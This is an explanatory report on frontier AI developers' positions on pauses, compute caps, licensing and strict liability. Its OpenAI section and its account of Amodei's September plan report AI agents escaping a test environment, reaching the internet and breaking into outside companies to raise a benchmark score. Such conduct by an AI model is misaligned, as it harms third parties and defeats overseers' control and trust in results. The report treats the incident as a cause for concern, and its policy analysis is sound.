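# Where safety-focused developers stand on pauses, compute caps, licensing and liability for frontier AI

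## What are the four measures, and which developers call themselves cautious?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be once systems become much more capable than people. People who expect it to be very hard, pessimists for short, tend to want four measures from government. The first is a halt to the training of more capable models. The second is a cap on compute, the computing power that goes into a model. The third is licensing, which would require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a new model. The fourth is strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their models cause even if they took every reasonable care.

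Some of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable at a given time) share part of the worry. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all warned of extinction, and the founders of Safe Superintelligence named the company after their aim. A pessimist who doubts that the race will stop may back the most careful developer as a lesser evil, by working there, buying its products or speaking up for it in Washington. Whether this makes sense depends on whether the developer supports the measures the pessimist wants or spends some of its influence on defeating them.

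*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, summarizes the pessimists' case. They point out that engineers do not write a modern model's behavior line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from these how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers have also failed at easier problems. Users still find inputs that get around a model's restrictions, and some models cheat on tasks or lie despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, which would rule out learning from accidents.

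They do not try to prove this, and their policy argument rests on a much weaker claim. They regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if someone builds AI that can outperform humans on all tasks. So a person can want all four measures while thinking alignment will probably succeed.

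### A halt

A pause gives alignment research time to catch up. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 22, 2023, with more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs were to agree to this themselves, and if they could not do so quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other research could continue. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and the labs were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit.

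The letter gave no way to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which suggested using the total computation in a training run. The institute conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, and judged six months too short for other countries to catch up. That lead has since narrowed. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They conclude that a halt must cover every country.

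Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that the labs of 2023 would have had little use for the extra time because their models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His objection applies mainly to a pause that starts early and has a fixed length, whereas newer demands set conditions instead. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts, has about 134,000 signatures and calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, has since taken up this demand.

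### A compute cap

To enforce a halt, inspectors need something they can count. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) why compute suits this purpose. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but the chips behind large models are scarce and expensive, and a single firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them.

The strictest detailed cap is in MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. States would have to move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into monitored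 facilities. They would also have to let inspectors confirm what their chips are doing.

MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the compute used to train existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4×10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre proposes a cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, along with a limit on how fast a model may run. When he published it in March 2025, his cap exceeded the compute used to train any system. MIRI's plan would therefore require developers to use less compute than they already do, while Aguirre's would have left them some room to grow.

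A cap also differs from a compute threshold, above which developers have extra duties but may still train models. A cap becomes less effective over time because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit. MIRI would also restrict research into better training methods, a much greater restriction on scientists.

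### Licensing

Under licensing, an official examines a particular model and the developer bears the burden of proof before anyone gets hurt, whereas a cap treats every large training run alike. The usual precedents are the US regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies them to training AI models, releasing their weights and giving customers access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how a government could acquire licensing power in steps. Companies would first notify it of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and in time might need approval for particular runs.

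Aguirre proposes sorting systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer of a system strong in two of these would have to register before training and get national authorities to approve a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level. If the system is strong in all three, the developer would also need approval of its safety and security plan before training.

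Mandatory evaluation resembles licensing but is much weaker. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have proposed both. Their 2023 outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA's copy), calls for an independent oversight body to license developers of models such as GPT-4. Their later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing program and hand over materials on request. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, but one that took part could release its model whatever the tests found.

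Scher and colleagues argue that even real licensing is inadequate because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. They think an official could have good grounds for refusing a license to build superintelligence but none for granting one.

### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil starts with the example of dynamite. If a blaster's rubble hits a passer-by, the blaster is liable, however careful the work. Under negligence, by contrast, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil argues that a developer that runs all the standard tests would probably escape liability when a criminal gets around a model's safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would not hold. This is the central point for pessimists, because if the best known precautions are inadequate, a rule that penalizes developers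 only for omitting them is too weak.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states that covers developers of general-purpose models who have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run. They would pay for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not plead that the model acted on its own, or use contracts to shift liability to customers. Courts would decide liability after the harm occurred. The bill would not forbid any training run or release, and a certificate of good practice would not protect a company. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable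 for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short companion paper, adds that victims can hardly prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs.

Liability is weakest against human extinction, the outcome pessimists fear most, because no one could sue afterward, as Weil acknowledges. Damages beyond a company's assets also add no further deterrence. He proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, in proportion to the larger disaster that might have happened. This works only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could deter harms 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable one, but with only 10, they would probably not deter the worst risks. Aguirre treats liability as a quick first step while governments build a regulator.

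### The developers

Anthropic is the most explicit in calling itself cautious. "We have tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit," Amodei wrote in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's founding idea as a "Race to the Top," in which a company that builds carefully and succeeds commercially puts pressure on competitors to copy its safety practices. Amodei thinks the strategy works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

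OpenAI's charter, as Aguirre quotes it, sets the goal of "artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity". That goal is about who benefits, and OpenAI's claim to caution rests more on other statements. The 2023 pause letter quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of compute used for new models. Scher and colleagues quote its chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

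Google DeepMind's mission, which Aguirre also quotes, is "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", with no mention of caution. The clearest evidence of concern is that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, joined Altman and Amodei in signing a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

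Safe Superintelligence is the smallest of the four. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, launched it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They announced that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead, a promise that sets no limit on speed.

Other companies also build frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are useful mainly as a contrast, because neither has made caution its main claim on public trust. Comparing their conduct with that of the self-described cautious developers helps show whether caution makes a difference when a law is at stake.

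### Kinds of evidence

Remarks are the weakest evidence of what a company wants, because they require no sacrifice and bind nobody. The same is true of signing an open letter. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, as The Decoder reported, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

A published position counts for more, since critics can hold the company to its wording. Published positions include chief executives' essays and scaling policies, which are companies' own rules linking model capabilities to safeguards. A draft law counts for even more, because its author has to settle who decides and what happens to a company that disobeys. Amodei stops a little short of a draft law in his November 2026 essay, where he offers an "early outline" of legislation built on five principles.

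Lobbying shows how a company responds to rules that may soon bind it. Aguirre complains that AI companies say they support reasonable regulation but then oppose nearly every specific bill. Weil gives the example of Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier AI. Anthropic endorsed "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes", but its proposal tied a developer's liability to falling short of best practices or relevant standards. The quoted phrase alone would suggest that the company supported strict liability.

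The strongest evidence is an act that gives up money, time or control. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and by November it had begun working with them. Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue for its mission is still only a published statement until someone checks the particular case. An act is also weaker evidence if it was compelled. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department had applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Altman called this "bad news". The limited launch may have cost OpenAI sales, but it is little evidence of what the company would have chosen freely.

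Many positions are also conditional, usually on rivals doing the same. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", a passage that the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, quotes and criticizes. Such a statement commits the company to nothing until others agree, and until then nobody can find out whether it was sincere, whereas people can see right away if a company breaks an unconditional promise.

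Pessimists cannot simply dismiss the condition, though. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, describe the developers as stuck in a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone changes little. A fairer test is whether the company works to bring the condition about. The Internet Governance Project doubts that Anthropic's plan for research on verification is enough, since the hard part is getting rival states to commit.

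The condition also matters less for some measures than for others. A halt or a cap loses much of its value if a foreign rival carries on. A national licensing or liability law would bind every developer that sells in the country, so fear of domestic competitors is no reason to oppose it. Weil notes that developers might move abroad, though they would still be liable for harm in countries with strict rules, at least where courts could reach their assets. Developers can also take some steps on their own. According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability on to smaller firms, and any one developer could drop those terms.

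## On what terms would these developers accept a halt?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said during 2026 that AI development may have to slow down, and each has made this depend on rivals slowing down too. Two promises do not require rivals to slow down. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition had been met.

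### Anthropic

In January 2026 Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage at Davos, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Amodei thought AI might outdo people at everything within one or two years. Hassabis expected five to ten, and Amodei said he wished Hassabis were right. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, remarked that Amodei could just slow down, he answered that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce.

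A few days later he made the case at length in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable, because if one company held back, others would build the same systems almost as soon, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes him calling China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and reports his view that it was the country most likely to overtake the US. He proposed denying China advanced chips and using the time gained to build more carefully. Press reports in February described him as open to a slowdown that China matched and that both sides could verify.

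Anthropic went further on June 4, 2026, when it published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro of its research institute and co-founder Jack Clark. The piece is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and might never happen, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

Much of the evidence came from Anthropic itself. In May 2026 its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a small training program. Claude made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster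 in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Their method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

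Choosing what to work on was the part of research that AI systems still did badly. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude for a better next step. In April 2026 a Claude model acting as judge preferred the AI's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore often improve on a researcher's mistake, but it could not yet replace the researcher. By September Amodei thought this had changed. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

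Anthropic argued from this trend that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, so that alignment research and society could keep up. Today's models occasionally misbehave, and if each generation builds the next, the faults could grow more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. If its leading rivals held back too, and a system existed to check that they had, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

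Those terms commit Anthropic to little. "We expect" is a forecast, the pause would be temporary, and the checking systems do not exist. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but it did not propose answers. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) said the condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. Still, Anthropic said an effective slowdown would probably be good, which Amodei had not said in his January essay.

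In November Amodei described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The last two reasons are hard to reconcile with the position in June, when the obstacle to a pause was that nobody could verify it, which research might fix. Those two reasons would still apply even if every rival agreed to stop and let inspectors in. Amodei still wanted development to slow, and by then Anthropic had begun to slow itself a little. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

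### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

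OpenAI offered to end the race by joining its competitor, an unusual answer to the problem of rivals because it requires no inspectors, no treaty and no matching halt from the other side. If OpenAI had believed Amodei's January forecast of one to two years, Anthropic would have been close to the trigger. But OpenAI would also have had to judge that Anthropic was safety-conscious enough and would get there first, and a company that thinks it is ahead never has to ask whether its rival is safe enough. OpenAI and Anthropic went on competing.

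OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but its newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, doesn't include the promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure that serious alignment or safety problems are solved "before proceeding further with our work". Read strictly, that is a halt that would end when the problems were solved, but he doesn't say what would trigger it, and OpenAI would decide when such a period had begun.

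Four days after Anthropic's June report, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the company's plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They called for an international organization to help coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", arguing that commercial and national competition is hard to escape. They also listed an automated AI researcher as a main goal, because they believe that alignment research needs AI systems working alongside people. On that view, halting too early would prevent the development of the tool needed to solve alignment. Pessimists object that an AI able to do the hardest alignment research may already be capable enough to be dangerous.

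OpenAI's actions in the summer are better evidence than its plans. On July 21 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's account that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the company's narrower statement in August that it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks. The pause was short and partial, and it followed a public embarrassment, but OpenAI did not wait for any rival to join.

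Altman's language changed at the same time. In an interview published on July 28, he said developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to Ground News' *Sam Altman is ready to decelerate*. He said society needed time to "harden" against each new level of capability. The next day he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials. He did not specify a trigger, length or conditions for a slowdown on either occasion.

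### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Hassabis has long held that a halt works only if everyone takes part. He has said he refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because only the signatories would have stopped, when the whole world, including China, would have to, and nobody could monitor it. He also thought a long moratorium could backfire. Chips and data centers would keep improving while AI research stood still, so when the ban ended, a talented amateur might have the computing power of a data center at home. This is a real problem for a halt that restricts only training, but much less of one for MIRI's draft treaty, which would monitor the chips themselves.

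At Davos he was milder. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he thought a "slightly slower pace" than his own forecast might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but said this would require some coordination. On July 14, 2026, Hassabis set out more concrete terms in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a US standards body, largely paid for by industry and overseen by the federal government, to test the most capable models. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also work on "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary".

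Hassabis did not say who would make that judgment. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted a board with an independent majority, answerable to the US government, and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, but the sanction he described was exclusion from the American market. That gives foreign developers a reason to submit their models for testing, but gives a Chinese company that sells mainly at home little reason to stop training. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that when Amodei published his plan for a slower pace in September, Hassabis replied that the "direction is correct" though the details needed refining. None of these statements commits Google DeepMind to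 slow down alone.

The only public sign of Safe Superintelligence's view is that Sutskever, who now runs the company, signed the July 2026 statement, according to Notebookcheck. In it, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development. The statement leaves open whether Safe Superintelligence would use those means. The company promised in 2024 to advance capabilities as fast as possible, and has yet to explain how a halt would fit with that promise.

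### The argument from rivals

All the conditions rest on the same argument. Suppose a developer believes a halt would make the world safer. If it halts and its rivals do not, they take its customers, researchers and investors, and the dangerous systems arrive anyway, perhaps a little later. If its rivals halt and it does not, it gains ground. So it continues in both cases, and its rivals do the same. The table ranks the outcomes for one developer from 4, the best, to 1, the worst.

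| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | 3: both safer, ranking unchanged | 1: lead lost, danger remains |
| Developer continues | 4: lead gained | 2: race goes on |

Continuing is worth one point more than stopping, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both continue and end up with 2, when both could have had 3 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios describes the AI labs' position the same way. Investors add to the pressure on a company that stops alone, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI.

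Anthropic's June statement describes a different game. A company that would pause once its rivals had verifiably paused prefers a shared halt to a solo lead, which swaps the 3 and the 4 in the table. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two stable outcomes, a joint halt and a race. This is called an assurance game. Proof that the other side has stopped is enough for a company to stop too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a company that knows its rival has stopped still gains by continuing, so inspections achieve nothing without penalties.

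Anthropic seems to see a halt as both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. It proposed to work on verification, which suits an assurance game, and warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", which is true of a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would probably have to be designed for the prisoner's dilemma, which is the harder case. MIRI's draft at least provides for inspectors. Any government that signed could punish a company on its own soil, but punishing a government would be far harder.

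A developer should not halt out of conscience without weighing what halting alone would achieve against what it would lose. Stopping alone is right if (*p* − *q*) × *D* is greater than *V*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe if everyone continues, *q* is the chance if only this developer stops, *D* is the harm of the catastrophe, and *V* is the value lost when the developer gives up its place. On *q*, Anthropic claims that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it changes who the front-runner is without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

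That does not settle the question, because *D* may be enormous. With about eight billion people alive, a lone halt that cut the chance of extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation. The argument needs the stronger claim that *q* is at least as high as *p*. Anthropic also makes a conditional version of this claim, saying that a slowdown that simply lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

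Whether it would do so depends on facts about the industry, some of which count against Anthropic. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. If a leading lab's releases show rivals what is possible and draw in capital, its absence would slow everyone somewhat. But Amodei also describes a way that Anthropic improves its competitors. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A company that had stopped training frontier models would attract fewer such recruits and lose some of this influence. Nobody has measured either effect, so a developer's estimate of *q* depends largely on how it sees its own influence.

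### How large is the lead, and what would chip controls add?

The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind. Scher and colleagues estimated that in late 2025 America led China by about six months. According to Anthropic's June figures, the length of task that models can complete alone had been doubling roughly every four months, so six months of progress meant tasks almost three times as long. In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. A six-month lead is too short to allow a delay of that length.

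A lead over China could allow a shorter halt, though, and export controls could extend that lead. At Davos, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei argued that if the United States did not sell advanced chips to China, the race would no longer be between the two countries but "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident" they could work out. On this reasoning, China is a reason to object only to a halt that lasts longer than the lead. The obstacle to a shorter halt is competition between companies in democratic countries, which a national law could remove by binding them all. Amodei's premises therefore allow a temporary compulsory halt at home, and the export controls he wants would allow a longer one. His objection to such a halt in November had to rest on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that it can be built safely.

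Export controls also have drawbacks for anyone who hopes for a treaty. The policy Minton Beddoes described at Davos was to go as fast as possible and sell China chips anyway, so the lead was not growing as Amodei wanted. If Washington did cut off supply, Beijing might see a proposed mutual slowdown as an attempt to keep China behind. Amodei asks for both coordination with China and firm export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. That work may make Anthropic useful to Washington in a negotiation, but Beijing is unlikely to accept the company as a neutral party.

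The case for a halt also depends on open models, not only on the lead over Chinese laboratories. Hassabis told Axios in July that the hacking abilities of current systems, along with graver biological and nuclear threats, could be present within 18 months in open models that no government controls. This prospect weakens the case for a halt by a few American companies but strengthens the case for one that includes open models, because delay at the frontier also delays whatever others copy from it.

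### Could anyone check?

Anthropic distinguishes detecting a violation (noticing that somebody is training a prohibited model) from the harder task of verifying compliance (establishing that nobody is). It considers even detection much more difficult for AI than for earlier weapons, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and the chips and electricity they use have many ordinary purposes. Whoever continues in secret could also take the lead from those who stop.

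MIRI proposes monitoring the hardware. A training run leaves little trace outside the building, so MIRI's draft treaty relies on inspectors at monitored facilities. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both imply that satellites and intelligence agencies would not be enough and that someone would need access to data centers in China and the United States. Granting that access is a political decision for the two governments, and a company's research program can do little more than make the inspections cheaper and less intrusive.

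Anthropic cites as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. Anthropic notes that such regimes took decades to build and that AI does not allow that much time. The precedent is also discouraging because the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking the treaty, and inspection could not make Russia comply.

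Verifying a pause is much easier between American companies. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, like those now working inside Anthropic, "the key step" for verifying any commitment to a slower pace. People who can see a company's training pipeline could also confirm that training had stopped. The June condition of a verifiable pause could therefore become fairly realistic within the United States once other developers host such evaluators too. Nothing similar exists with China. The nearest step is an incident-reporting hotline between the two governments, which Amodei welcomed in November. It would pass on news of accidents without limiting anyone's training.

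### Does antitrust law forbid an agreement?

US antitrust law is an obstacle to a developer that wants to arrange a halt with its competitors. The law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products resembles an agreement to limit output. Good motives are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected that justification. Amodei acknowledges the problem in general terms in his September essay, calling some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging".

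Antitrust law is an obstacle only to a private agreement to halt. A company may stop training by itself, and competitors may jointly ask Congress to impose a halt on all of them, because antitrust law does not bar petitioning the government. Congress could also exempt an agreement on safety grounds, and a federally supervised body of the kind Hassabis proposes might give its members some legal cover. Antitrust law can therefore explain why the three laboratories have not signed a pact, but it does not explain why none of them has asked for a law that would halt them all.

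### An excuse open to everyone

Critics of the developers object that the argument from rivals would justify any of them in continuing, at any level of risk. OpenAI and Anthropic can each point to the other and to China, and a Chinese laboratory can point to both with better reason, since the Americans are ahead. The reasoning in the payoff table holds however dangerous the technology is, as long as a solo lead still looks attractive. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes the version of the argument that relies on China. In its account, Amodei fears weapons, mass manipulation and total surveillance from AI in general, and then treats the Chinese government's possession of it as part of the reason his own company must build it.

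The usual defense is that the world gains if a careful developer stays ahead of careless ones. But nearly every developer believes it is the careful one, and they cannot all be right. Outsiders also note that the argument fits the developer's commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company asking for a slower race is winning it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June report.

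Suspicions about developers' motives are reasonable, but they do not refute the developers' arguments. A halt that froze the current ranking would benefit the leading company but also undermine the growth on which a trillion-dollar valuation depends, so motive is a poor guide. A more useful question is whether the developer's reasoning would ever lead it to stop.

Amodei promises in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible. China would still be building AI in that case, and by his January reasoning a halt by Anthropic would accomplish as little then as now. So rivals don't decide the matter for him when the danger is certain enough, and his willingness to continue today rests mainly on the belief that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Pessimists disagree with that belief, which supports Anthropic's case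 more than its argument about China does.

The promise would mean more if Anthropic had said what evidence would change its mind. Amodei gives no test and does not say who inside the company would apply it. The hope of persuading Beijing has a similar gap. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the January essay, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, asks how Amodei could ever find evidence strong enough to make China stop, and suggests that convincing proof of misalignment might not exist until somebody builds the misaligned system.

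There is also some evidence that the argument overstates the harm of acting alone. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks in the winter, both without a guarantee that rivals would do the same. These short interruptions are no substitute for a halt, but they suggest that a leading developer can give up weeks without disaster. No leading developer has tried giving up months, so it is unknown how many it could.

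### What employees have said

Some employees describe the danger more bluntly than their chief executives do. In a comment quoted by Axios, Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's technical staff and signed the July statement, likened the coming burst of AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction out of control and argued that people will survive only if they agree to slow the race. His colleague Alex Zhao, a research scientist, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Both were writing in support of the statement, whose signatories accepted, as their employers do, that no single laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

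## What does "pacing the frontier" restrict, and how far short of a halt is it?

The employees titled their statement *Pacing the Frontier*, and "pacing" has since become the developers' usual word for slowing down without stopping. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the main request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The word "automated" narrows the target to AI systems that help build other AI systems. The signatories asked for the tools to limit this development but did not yet ask the government to limit anything.

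The statement had more than 1,200 signatures when it appeared on July 28, 2026, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, put the number at 1,324 on August 2. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives. One of them was Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The statement is therefore weak evidence that staff disagree with their employers, and better evidence that OpenAI wanted Washington to hear the request. A week later Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress from New Jersey, backed it. His statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), went further than the signatories and called for mandatory rules.

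*How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a set level of capability. A halt with no set end date also fits that definition. Amodei uses the word more narrowly.

### Amodei's plan in September

In his September 12 essay, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training more capable models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

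Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He thought companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Second, he was alarmed by the July break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worried about what equally misaligned agents could do with greater capabilities. Within six to twelve months, he wrote, a group of such agents might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation to support this worry. He also acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic, and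 urged every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

A slower pace directly reduces the danger from self-improvement, but by itself it does nothing about agents that already misbehave. Those agents need better training and containment, so the time gained helps with them only if developers use it for that work. Amodei accepts this, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

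His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each frontier company would host embedded evaluators, such as staff of the nonprofit METR. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. His description gives them no power to stop a training run, so this step wouldn't slow anyone down by itself.

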